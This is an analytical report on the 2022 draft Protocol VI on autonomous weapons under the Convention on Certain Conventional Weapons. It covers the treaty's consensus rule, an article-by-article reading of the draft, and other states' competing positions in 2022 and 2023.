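# The draft "Protocol VI" on autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2026

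## The Convention, its consensus rule and the road to the draft

Draft Protocol VI is a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Eleven states from Latin America, Africa and Asia submitted it in Geneva in July 2022 as a sixth protocol to an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The parties to the Convention adopt new protocols by consensus, so a single government can block one. This rule shaped the draft's history, including the years before it was written.

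### A framework and five protocols

States adopted the Convention on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describes its purpose as banning or restricting weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately. The Convention itself has general provisions on joining, leaving and amending it. All rules on particular weapons are in its protocols, each of which covers one kind.

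Protocol I prohibits weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body. Protocol II, which the parties rewrote in 1996, restricts mines and booby traps. Protocol III prohibits attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons. Protocol IV (1995) prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently, and Protocol V (2003) covers unexploded and abandoned munitions after a war. Protocol IV is the obvious model for anyone worried about a new technology, because states agreed to the ban before anyone had used the weapon.

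A state that joins the Convention becomes a High Contracting Party. The Wikipedia article *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* puts their number at 128. On joining, a state must accept at least two protocols of its choice, and it may accept others later. In July 2023, 119 of the Convention's 126 parties had accepted Protocol I, but only 97 had accepted Protocol V. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that accepted it are still bound by it among themselves.

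Articles 5 and 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) set out the procedure for making a new protocol. Any High Contracting Party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover. The proposal goes to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties whether they want a conference. If a majority of at least eighteen agree, the Secretary-General must promptly call one and invite every state, including those that are not parties. States can also take up a proposal at a Review Conference, the Convention's main conference, which the parties normally hold every five years. Either way, the conference adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to it.

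Only a majority is needed to call the conference, and only twenty acceptances (fewer than a sixth of the parties) to bring the protocol into force. The difficulty lies in the seven words on how a protocol is adopted.

### What consensus means here

States adopted the Convention in 1980 by consensus, meaning that none objected, and the parties read Article 8 as requiring the same for every protocol. The word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 nor the rules of procedure. Under Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8".

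According to a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011) by Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, some states in 1980 opposed a strict consensus rule and agreed to adopt the Convention by consensus only because they had so few differences over its terms. They did not think they had settled the matter permanently. Caughley accepted that adopting a protocol requires consensus, but he argued that lesser decisions, such as choosing between two rival drafts, do not.

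Practice has gone against him. In a statement printed in the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), the president of the Second Review Conference affirmed that the parties had proceeded by consensus and taken no decisions by vote. The argument hardly matters for the expert group on autonomous weapons, because the parties wrote consensus into its mandate. The version reprinted by the United Nations (2025) requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

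Under the consensus rule, a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by keeping quiet. Caughley defends the rule on the grounds that it pushes states towards compromises that more of them will then support. But it also lets any one state block a mandate, a report or even the ordinary running of a meeting. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the others restricted the participation of observers, and that delegations ended up meeting informally. A government that wants nothing to do with a protocol can decline to accept it, but the consensus rule also lets that government stop all the others from adopting it.

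### Two treaties made outside, and one that failed inside

States have twice responded to deadlock in the Convention by negotiating a treaty outside it. In May 1996 the First Review Conference closed with a stricter Protocol II but no total ban on anti-personnel landmines, although more than 40 states already supported one. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes what followed. Canada invited the pro-ban governments to Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking everyone to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria supplied a draft. The negotiating conference in Oslo allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed, and only states that had formally backed the project could vote. The United States asked for an exception with Korea in mind, and the others refused. Under a consensus rule, it could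 have held up the treaty until it got the exception. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty.

Cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bomblets over a wide area, followed a similar path. At the 2006 Review Conference, six states proposed a mandate to negotiate on them, and 27 countries soon backed it, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. The European Union offered a weaker alternative that did not mention negotiations. After Norway started a separate process outside the Convention, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating inside it and called for a mandate to do so, according to Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW*. Norway's process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008, but the major producers did not sign it.

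The talks inside the Convention continued regardless and led to an earlier "Protocol VI", on cluster munitions. The Irish government used that name for the draft in a 2012 answer to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reported strong support from the United States and at least tacit support from most other big producers, including China, India, Israel and Russia. France's delegate argued that the draft would affect four to five times as many stockpiled weapons as the 2008 treaty alone. Opponents, many of them parties to that treaty, answered that it would allow continued use of weapons they had already renounced.

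The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) describes the final exchanges on 25 November 2011. The United States offered late amendments. After a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica, speaking for itself and 49 other states, declared that there was no consensus, and the president dropped the draft.

Seven of those fifty states (Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Panama and Uruguay) later joined the sponsors of the autonomous weapons draft. Of the other sponsors, the Philippines had supplied the chair who wrote the 2011 text, and Argentina had regretted its failure. The consensus rule is therefore not purely a tool of the military powers, since in 2011 mostly smaller states used it against a text that those powers wanted. Opposition from fifty states is still different from opposition from one or two, although either is enough to block a text under the rule.

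These cases suggest a trade-off for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. They can get a strong text quickly by negotiating outside the Convention, but probably without the states that make the weapons. Those states take part in the Convention's talks, but the consensus rule lets any one of them block an agreement.

### Autonomous weapons reach the agenda

The Convention's parties first took up the subject in November 2013. France's ambassador, who was chairing that year's meeting, proposed an informal discussion of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and the parties agreed to hold four days of talks in May 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). They met informally again in 2015 and 2016, but none of the three years' meetings had a mandate to negotiate.

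In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties. The decision, reprinted by the United Nations (2017), gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 under an Indian chair. The first session was due in April or August, but the experts did not meet until November. In 2019 they completed a set of eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The principles were real agreements, but they were too general to commit anyone to much.

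*Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun 2022), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the positions held in 2021. A large number of states wanted binding rules, and the International Committee of the Red Cross joined them that year. The United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct. Russia held that existing law was enough. Support was also growing for a "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but states could not agree on which weapons to prohibit.

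The group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that the coming Review Conference adopt a political declaration and then a mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States called the declaration, as drafted, premature. Others worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia opposed the whole plan and wanted to renew the old mandate. The experts agreed on a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that they had reached no consensus. The substance went into a summary for which the chair alone was responsible.

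That left the Sixth Review Conference, on 13–17 December 2021, with little to decide. It adopted a mandate that delegations had largely worked out in private beforehand. The group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", but had no authority to negotiate a treaty. It would meet for ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked movement towards binding rules. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the institute's chapter for the following year, attributed much of the failure to agree a substantive report to Russia and a few others, particularly India and Cuba. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States and its allies opposed a treaty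 mandate but might have accepted a compromise, whereas Russia resisted even that.

Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, said in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". At the same conference, during a dispute over incendiary weapons, Ireland complained that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states", a remark quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). Five of the sixteen (Austria, Chile, Mexico, Norway and South Africa) had been among the fifty states that stopped the cluster munitions protocol ten years earlier, though they could fairly reply that they had objected together, after years of having their concerns ignored.

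### From six sponsors to thirteen

The future sponsors of the draft came together that same year. Bruun traced the group to an initiative by Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay, which submitted a joint paper to the experts. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Palestine had joined them by late September. Nigeria had become the eleventh member by early December, and Guatemala and Kazakhstan then brought the number to thirteen. Guatemala spoke for the "G13" on 13 December, the opening day of the Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*.

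None of the thirteen states is a major military power, so they had little leverage over the states that had said no. But they came from three continents, and a protocol needs only twenty acceptances to enter into force. If all thirteen accepted one, they would need seven more.

### The Roadmap of March 2022

Under the new mandate, the group began with a plan of procedure, the United Nations' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Ten of the thirteen members, all but Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru, put their names to it and submitted it midway through the experts' March session. Russia's procedural objections had already pushed that session into informal mode.

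The sponsors had found a foothold in the wording of the mandate. It told the experts to take into account "the example of existing protocols within the Convention", and the Convention's preamble speaks of continuing to codify and develop the law of armed conflict. Read together, they argued, these passages pointed towards a protocol. They proposed to get there in three steps:

1. The experts would formally recognise the common ground from earlier discussions, such as the importance of human control, the duty to review new weapons for legality, and the responsibility of states for unlawful acts involving autonomous weapons.
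2. They would elaborate that common ground in a report to the annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties. The sponsors supplied an outline, including provisional language on what to prohibit.
3. They would recommend that the annual meeting give the next expert group a mandate to start negotiating a legally binding instrument.

The order was deliberate. The Philippines said that the experts already shared many understandings, but that opponents had kept them off the record in 2021. It reasoned that recording them would make it harder to claim that negotiations were premature. This account comes from *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban.

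The outline for the second step also contained working definitions. The sponsors did not think the experts needed an exact technical definition before negotiating. They proposed to call a weapon system autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without direct human input. Because a weapon can break the law without killing anyone, they left out the word "lethal", which India, Israel and Russia had insisted on keeping. They defined "meaningful human control", the standard that supporters of new rules want, as human judgment in decisions about using the weapon, together with the practical ability of operators to supervise it, intervene and shut it down.

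Some of the common ground the sponsors listed came directly from the guiding principles and was unlikely to be disputed. The sponsors were more optimistic about other parts. They included the proposition that a weapon selecting and engaging targets without any human control would be unlawful, but in 2021 Canada, Israel and the United States had opposed "human control" as agreed language, and France, Japan and Russia were among those who denied that humanitarian law explicitly requires human involvement. The outline for the second step went further and had the experts recognise that new binding rules "are needed", which was the point in dispute.

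The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 70 parties that had called for negotiations on a binding instrument, more than half the membership. But a majority could not force a decision under the Roadmap, because the experts' report needed consensus and, by the parties' settled practice, so did the negotiating mandate. The sponsors did not try Article 8, which allowed a majority to call a conference. That would have got them a negotiation, but any party could still have vetoed the final text. Campaigners such as Acheson were by now urging the sponsors to take the issue out of the Convention. The sponsors stayed, and in July, with no prospect of a negotiating mandate, they tabled a complete protocol of their own.

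## What the 2022 draft says, article by article

Argentina and ten other states submitted *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) for the expert group's session of 25–29 July, and the UN issued it as an official document on 9 August. It has seven articles on three pages, with no preamble and one footnote.

The issued text lists eleven sponsors: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Two early accounts list only eight: Acheson (2022), *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, and Anand and Puscas (2023), *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison published by the UN's disarmament research institute. Their lists probably go back to a version that El Salvador, Guatemala and Kazakhstan had not yet joined. A press release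 of 25 July 2022 from the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva, *Philippines, like-minded states propose draft treaty on autonomous weapon systems*, mentions "ten other countries" but names only nine, omitting Guatemala. Palestine and Peru, the other two members of the group of thirteen, did not sponsor the 2022 draft, but UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists both among the fourteen sponsors of the 2023 draft.

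Comments on the drafting that carry no source's name are the author's own.

### Articles 1 and 2: scope and definitions

Article 1 applies the protocol to "all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapon systems", a phrase adapted from the expert group's own title. Anand and Puscas note that states in the group understand "emerging technologies" differently, and the draft does not define the term. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. The owner of an old naval gun that picks its own targets could argue that the gun is not an emerging technology and so falls outside the protocol. The sponsors could have avoided the problem by applying the protocol simply to autonomous weapon systems.

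The article also protects every state's "inherent right" of access to peaceful uses of new technology, including artificial intelligence. This provision was unlikely to be controversial, since the expert group's guiding principles already contained a similar assurance.

Article 2 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that has autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting, targeting and engaging, and that applies force without human intervention. The sponsors dropped the Roadmap's reference to sensor data, so the definition now depends on the word "autonomy", which the draft does not define. They also added "targeting" without saying how it differs from selecting.

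Like the Roadmap, the draft omits the word "lethal". Boulanin supports the omission, arguing that lethality depends more on how someone uses a weapon than on its design. The omission conflicts with China's and Russia's papers for the same session, and the word remains in the expert group's later list of elements for an instrument, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

The definition of meaningful human control keeps the Roadmap's two parts, judgment and intervention. People must exercise enough judgment to preserve "human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability" in decisions about using a weapon, and operators must be able to supervise it, direct it or hold it back, and abort its operation. Sufficient judgment would be much harder for an inspector to test for than an abort function, because the definition sets no level beyond whatever is "necessary", so two governments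 could disagree about the same weapon. The Roadmap was a little more concrete, requiring that a human be able to judge whether an attack's effects were legally and morally acceptable, and that a human user be responsible for them.

The two definitions also fit together awkwardly. An autonomous weapon applies force "without human intervention", but meaningful human control includes human intervention, so the draft might seem to define every autonomous weapon as uncontrolled. No party could then lawfully have one, and the draft's later rules on reviewing and securing autonomous weapons would make little sense. It is more sensible to read the definition as covering weapons that can attack without anyone intervening, even if an operator could step in.

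### Article 3(1): the ban and the word "and"

Article 3 begins with the ban. It makes it unlawful to develop, produce, possess, acquire, deploy, transfer or use an autonomous weapon system "under any circumstances" if:

- the weapon's autonomy is "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control"; **and**
- using it "does not comply" with the principles of international humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience.

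The draft's examples for the humanitarian-law condition include weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example because they are wounded or have surrendered), and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate.

The list of forbidden acts is broad. Anand and Puscas contrast it with a proposal by Chile and Mexico that covered only development and use. Because the list includes possession, a party that already owned such weapons would have to get rid of them, but the draft sets no deadline or procedure.

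The more serious problem is that the draft joins the ban's two conditions with "and", so read literally, the ban covers a weapon only if it meets both. A party could build a weapon that no human can supervise or stop, as long as its use complied with humanitarian law. Such a ban would add little to the law on using weapons, since attacks that violate humanitarian law are already illegal, but it would add something to the law on developing, possessing and transferring them.

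The sponsors, however, apparently intended two separate prohibitions. The Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva said in a press release that the treaty would ban weapons "incapable of being controlled by humans" and that the ban "also covers" those that do not comply with humanitarian law. Anand and Puscas likewise treat attacks outside meaningful human control as prohibited in their own right. But one sponsor's press release is weak evidence of what eleven states meant, and lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, so a government that wanted a narrow ban could rely on the text.

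Some governments did want a ban covering only weapons that met every condition on a list. China's paper for the same session listed five features of an unacceptable weapon, and Acheson reports that China insisted a weapon must have all five to qualify.

The reference to public conscience offers one way around the problem. If delegating an attack to a machine offends public conscience, any weapon designed to attack outside human control automatically meets the other condition. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued along these lines in a briefing paper, citing opinion surveys and the objections of Nobel peace laureates, faith leaders and AI experts. The argument relies on the Martens Clause, a rule of customary law under which the principles of humanity and public conscience protect people in cases that no treaty covers. But Russia told the July session that the clause gives no basis for special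 restrictions on autonomous weapons, and the draft names nobody to settle such a dispute. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix the problem more reliably.

### What changed from the Roadmap

The "and" already appeared in paragraph 21 of the sponsors' March Roadmap, four months before the draft. The sponsors revised both of the conditions it connects but kept the "and".

The Roadmap's ban applied to weapons designed to attack outside "a responsible chain of human command and control". A commander with proper authority who launches a weapon and then loses all contact with it arguably meets that test. The July wording, "meaningful human control", is stricter because its definition includes the ability to supervise and abort. With this change, the sponsors also moved away from the position of France and Germany, whose 2021 outline used the chain of command as its test.

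The other change is from "cannot comply" with humanitarian law to "does not comply". Nobody could ever lawfully use a weapon that *cannot* comply, and a state can assess that before building it. Whether a weapon *does* comply depends on where and how someone uses it. The July wording therefore covers weapons that are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, but it is a poor test for a ban on development, since a weapon still being designed has no use to assess.

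### Does Article 3(2) close the gap?

Article 3(2) obliges each party to take measures to keep any weapon with autonomous features under meaningful human control throughout its "entire life cycle". If a party acts in good faith, this obligation covers most of what the ban leaves out. A government that fields a weapon its operators cannot stop has failed to retain control, even if the ban does not cover that weapon.

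The rule is still weaker than a ban. A party must institute measures, and it could argue that it had done so even if they proved inadequate. The section does not expressly forbid selling an uncontrollable weapon or keeping one in storage. Governments could also dispute what control across a life cycle requires. Acheson reports that Canada, commenting on similar language in a European paper, did not take it to require real-time control over every system in every case. A government could try to read the 2022 draft the same way, though that would be hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of control, which includes the power to abort.

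If Article 3(2) is applied in full, it would rule out every weapon beyond human control, while the ban, read literally, would cover only some of them. The regulation would then reach further than the prohibition, which is odd in a two-tier approach that is supposed to prohibit the worst weapons and regulate the rest. This is probably the best textual argument that the sponsors meant "or".

### The other duties in Article 3

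Article 3(3) requires parties to keep their weapon systems from relying on data sets that "can perpetuate or amplify social biases", such as those of gender and race. The Roadmap had only recognised a need to address the risk. The new duty is strict because it covers data sets that can perpetuate bias even if they do not actually do so, which includes almost any large collection of data about people.

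Article 3(4), which has no counterpart in the Roadmap, obliges parties to ensure that weapon systems do not cause lasting environmental damage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits only damage that is "widespread, long-term and severe". The draft does not require the damage to be widespread or severe, so lasting pollution in a single shell crater might breach it.

Read literally, both sections apply to all of a party's weapons, including rifles and artillery, and not only to autonomous ones. So does the duty to review weapons in Article 4(1). A party could argue that Article 1 confines the whole protocol to emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapons. The sponsors probably intended this, but a defence ministry would want the limit stated explicitly before accepting a rule on environmental damage from all its weapons.

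Article 3(5) requires national regulations for registering, tracking and analysing autonomous weapons, so that commanders and manufacturers can be held to account. The Roadmap had no register. The draft does not specify what a register should contain or whether other states could see it.

### Articles 4 to 7: review, risk and compliance

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must already check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Article 4 of the draft would extend a similar duty to every party to Protocol VI, and the duty would cover changes to a weapon that result from its own learning. Britain had asked in its March paper whether machine learning requires a new review. The draft would require one if the learning changes the weapon's effects or use. For a system that learns continuously, someone would have to decide which changes require a review.

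The review duty in Article 4(1) covers only weapons "under development or modification", whereas the Roadmap also mentioned acquisition. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad would not have to review it under this article, and the sponsors are more likely to buy such weapons than develop them.

The rest of Article 4 is uneven. Parties must be transparent about "all aspects" of developing autonomous weapons, with no exception for military secrets. Two sections later, the draft makes an allowance for national security and commercial secrecy, but it applies only to a duty to bring different disciplines into research. A state with an advanced weapons programme would be unlikely to accept the transparency rule as written. Another section says parties "shall" share good practices "on a voluntary basis", which leaves it unclear whether they have to.

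Article 5 is the least contentious part of the draft. It requires risk assessments, physical security, and protection against hacking and data spoofing (feeding false information to a system). Parties must also reduce the risk that weapons reach terrorists or other unintended users. Anand and Puscas found that the various proposals on risk were very similar, largely because they drew on the same guiding principles. The article ends by recommending regular training and other capacity-building, but doesn't say who should provide or pay for it.

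Article 6 obliges each party to prevent and suppress violations by people or on territory under its "jurisdiction or control". The wording closely follows the 1996 landmine protocol, but that protocol also calls for penal sanctions against people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The draft has no penal clause, no inspections and no body to investigate complaints. Parties that disagree would consult each other, directly or through the UN Secretary-General. The draft's only footnote provides that this article has no bearing on territorial disputes. That would suit a state such as Argentina, which claims the Falkland Islands while the United Kingdom controls them.

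Under Article 7, the parties would meet every year and, before each meeting, report on their compliance to the Convention's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. They could also add a technical annex and update it regularly, but the draft does not specify how they would adopt one. A Philippine delegate, Jonelle John Domingo, suggested that an annex might hold voluntary measures, apparently to appeal to states that wanted only such measures. The section on annual reports is still in quotation marks in the issued text, with no indication of what it quotes, which suggests that the sponsors finished in a hurry.

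### What the sponsors left out

In September 2021, ten states had taken a tougher position. According to Human Rights Watch, they argued that a new protocol should prohibit fully autonomous weapons, antipersonnel weapons, and weapons "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". The group's original six members had already proposed the antipersonnel ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the informal discussions* (2021) commended them for it.

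Eight of those ten states sponsored the 2022 draft, which contains neither the antipersonnel ban nor the ban on unpredictable weapons. The antipersonnel ban was already missing from the Roadmap. The sponsors do not seem to have explained these omissions. They may have wanted a text built from points the expert group was close to agreeing on. Domingo presented the draft as proof that eight years of discussion had produced enough elements to start negotiating, and a ban on targeting people was not yet one of them. Stop Killer Robots was still calling for such a ban on the day the July session opened.

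The draft also omits limits on use, relying instead on the general standard of meaningful human control. The Roadmap had listed measures to control a weapon's targets, how long it operates and over what area. In April 2022, ten of the eleven sponsors (all but El Salvador) had also joined a 23-state paper that proposed such limits. These limits are practical because a commander can set them before launch, and they still apply if contact is lost afterwards.

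### A loitering munition under the draft

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander launches one to search a set area for an hour and attack any military vehicle it recognises, without further approval. No source applies the draft to this case, so the analysis is this report's own.

The munition is an autonomous weapon system under Article 2. The commander has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but the munition picks the particular vehicle and attacks it.

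Whether the munition is under meaningful human control depends mainly on what happens after launch. If an operator watches a video feed and can call off the attack, it probably is, since the definition allows for control that is only "preventive". The case is less clear if the same operator is watching twenty munitions at once. If the munition has no link to its operator after launch, it is not under meaningful human control, because nobody can supervise it or abort the attack.

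Other texts would treat the munition differently. The philosopher Sean Welsh published two partial drafts of a Protocol VI in 2019. One required a human between the selection of a target and the attack, which would rule out the munition even with a video link. The other also counted a human's choice of target class as part of the control loop, so it might allow the munition even without a video link. Paragraph 18 of the Roadmap is garbled, but it appears to place any lethal weapon outside meaningful human control if nobody identifies its specific targets before activation. Both versions of the munition would fail that test. The sponsors left the paragraph out in July, which made the 2022 draft more permissive.

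The outcome under the ban then depends on how the "and" is read and on whether the use is lawful. An attack on tanks in an otherwise empty desert may comply with humanitarian law, but using a munition that misidentifies buses as troop carriers over a busy road would not.

| Munition and use | Ban read with "and" | Ban read with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can abort; lawful use | Not covered | Not covered |
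| Operator can abort; unlawful use | Not covered | Covered |
| Operator cannot abort; lawful use | Not covered | Covered |
| Operator cannot abort; unlawful use | Covered | Covered |

The unlawful attacks remain illegal under humanitarian law in every case. Article 3(2) matters most in the third row. A party that used the munition over the desert without a link would escape the literal ban but would still fail to retain human control. The munition's one-hour limit should not satisfy Article 3(2), which mentions "remote or controlled deactivation". The party could argue that a timer is a controlled form of deactivation, but a timer does not let an operator abort an attack in the thirtieth minute.

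Suppose the commander sets the munition to attack enemy fighters on foot. Under the 2021 position, it would be unlawful regardless of where it flew or who was watching. No article of the 2022 draft singles out weapons that target people, so the same tests apply, but they are much harder to pass. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, Brehm (2019) points out that attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not protected, and must spare anyone who is unconscious, wounded or surrendering. A tank is a military object whatever its crew intends, but the munition may not attack a fighter who has dropped a rifle and raised both hands. Human Rights Watch quotes the ten states themselves as saying that recognising surrender takes "human experience and emotion".

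A munition that cannot recognise surrender matches one of the draft's examples of non-compliance, but the literal ban does not cover it if its operator has a working abort button, because the weapon is then under human control. The bias rule in Article 3(3) might be a greater obstacle. Software that picks out fighters by their appearance has to be trained on data about people, and a profile such as "adult man carrying a long object" has a gender bias built in. A developer could try to avoid this by training the software to recognise only weapons or uniforms. A government could also use the munition over a stretch of front line that civilians had left, keep an operator watching for surrenders, and make a reasonable case that it had complied with the whole protocol.

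## How other states answered, 2022 and 2023

The Philippines presented the 2022 draft to the expert group on 25 July, the first day of the session. Acheson reports that its delegation, speaking for the sponsors, asked the others to consider the draft together with the March Roadmap. Delegations mostly discussed other matters. Iwamoto (2023), in *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations*, a day-by-day account published by Kyoto Sangyo University, records questions about the American, European, Chinese and Russian papers but no exchange about the draft protocol's articles. The silence probably did not mean approval, since a government that rejects any treaty has little reason to argue over the wording of one. Delegations also had until Friday to agree on a draft report submitted by the group's chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil.

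### The competing papers

States submitted ten papers in 2022, which Boulanin divides by premise. Britain, Russia and a group led by the United States considered humanitarian law sufficient. The others thought new limits were necessary, though only some asked for a treaty.

*Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a US-led paper whose other sponsors were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, mostly restates existing law. Under its principles, states must not design weapons to attack civilians, to cause civilian harm that is always excessive, or to carry out attacks for which no human command would be responsible. It adds a dozen good practices, such as realistic testing, operator training and incident reporting. Governments would apply the principles and practices at home "as appropriate". The United Kingdom separately proposed a manual of best practice,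 modelled on documents such as the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations.

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) proposed a two-tier approach. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate the rest. Commanders would have to limit a regulated weapon's area and operating time, understand it well enough to predict its behaviour, and be able to switch it off, "unless technically not feasible". The seven did not say whether they wanted a treaty. The word "completely" makes the proposed ban narrow, since almost any weapon an officer launches has some connection to human command.

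China called a weapon unacceptable only if it was lethal, acted without human intervention, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and evolved by learning on its own. According to Iwamoto, China suggested banning such weapons in a new protocol, with the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent. This put China closer than the United States to the sponsors on legal form, but few armies would want the weapon it proposed to ban. China's "acceptable" weapons stay under human control and people can stop them at any time, so a weapon that nobody can stop but that does not learn fits neither category.

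Russia's paper deals only with how existing law applies and proposes no new rules.

The loitering munition from the previous section illustrates how much these papers differ. Suppose it searches an empty stretch of desert for tanks for at most an hour, with no link to its operator.

| Sponsors | Would their paper rule out the munition? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and ten others | Yes, under the duty to retain human control | Binding on states that accept it |
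| United States and five others | Probably not, if its effects are predictable enough | None |
| Seven European states | Probably not, because a commander set its area and time | Left open |
| China | No, because it neither learns nor kills indiscriminately | Binding, if in a protocol |
| Russia | No | None |

### Is existing law enough?

Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, because the commander who launches one has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm and take precautions, as an artillery officer does. The Russian Foreign Ministry holds that this law "does not need to be modernized or adapted". On 26 July Russia asked supporters of the two-tier approach why a state would deliberately develop a weapon to harm civilians, and why the approach should apply only to autonomous weapons when it could apply to all weapons. In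 June the United States had said that an accident that kills civilians, though it may be tragic, does not necessarily violate the law.

Supporters of a treaty agreed that humanitarian law applies but objected that it doesn't settle how much human control an attack requires. Some of their opponents had come close to conceding this in 2021, when France, Japan and Russia denied that the law explicitly requires human involvement. A government could therefore field a weapon that nobody can call off and sincerely claim to be complying. National legal reviews don't resolve this, because each government applies its own standard. Argentina pointed out that countries that import weapons may not be able to assess them at all.

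Britain asked which features of a weapon would make it unlawful. New Zealand answered with the example of the Claymore mine, which the landmine treaty lets soldiers use only if a person sets it off. A rule on human control could likewise allow a weapon but restrict how it is operated. New Zealand noted that drones already have several modes of operation, which programmers can change in code.

The sponsors had the better argument on human control, but Russia's first question is harder to answer, because a ban on weapons that can never be used lawfully mostly forbids what is already illegal. Ireland made a similar complaint, though it wanted binding rules. Acheson (2022) reports in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* that Ireland told the group that saying "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither its mandate nor the public.

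### Unsettled definitions

The United States complained that delegations were using too many terms, among them "autonomous weapon systems", "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and China's "unacceptable" systems. The Russian Federation has since argued that the lack of an agreed definition "complicates the consideration of this topic". A loose definition could hamper armed forces. The United States noted in June that some existing weapons, including systems that shoot down missiles, select and attack targets, and that nobody calls those unethical. The head of its delegation repeated that "form should follow function", meaning that the experts should agree on the necessary limits before deciding whether to put them in a treaty.

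Stop Killer Robots replied that most of the papers already described the same thing, a weapon with autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. The sponsors had argued in the Roadmap that negotiations could begin without an exact technical definition. Their own draft leaves "autonomy" undefined, which partly supports the American concern. But negotiators can settle a definition as they write the rules that depend on it, so the missing definition is a better reason to draft carefully than to delay negotiations.

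### Would autonomy make attacks more precise?

India, Russia and the United States all argued on 26 July that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to civilians and give armed forces more control over their weapons. Russia argued that machines are free of human error, prejudice and emotion, or "devoid of weakness inherent in human beings", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*. The United States had also pointed out that these systems keep logs, which make attacks easier to investigate. If these governments are right, a broad ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

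Cuba answered that a disarmament forum is no place to discuss the virtues of weapons. "War in itself is a human error," its delegate said. Acheson (2022), in *Weapons don't save lives*, called the expected benefits fiction and cited drone strikes on weddings and funerals and bombs dropped on hospitals. Those examples show that accurate weapons do not prevent terrible choices of target. But people made most of those choices, so the examples are weak evidence about what autonomy would change. The evidence on the other side was no better, because the governments that promised greater precision were describing weapons they hoped to have.

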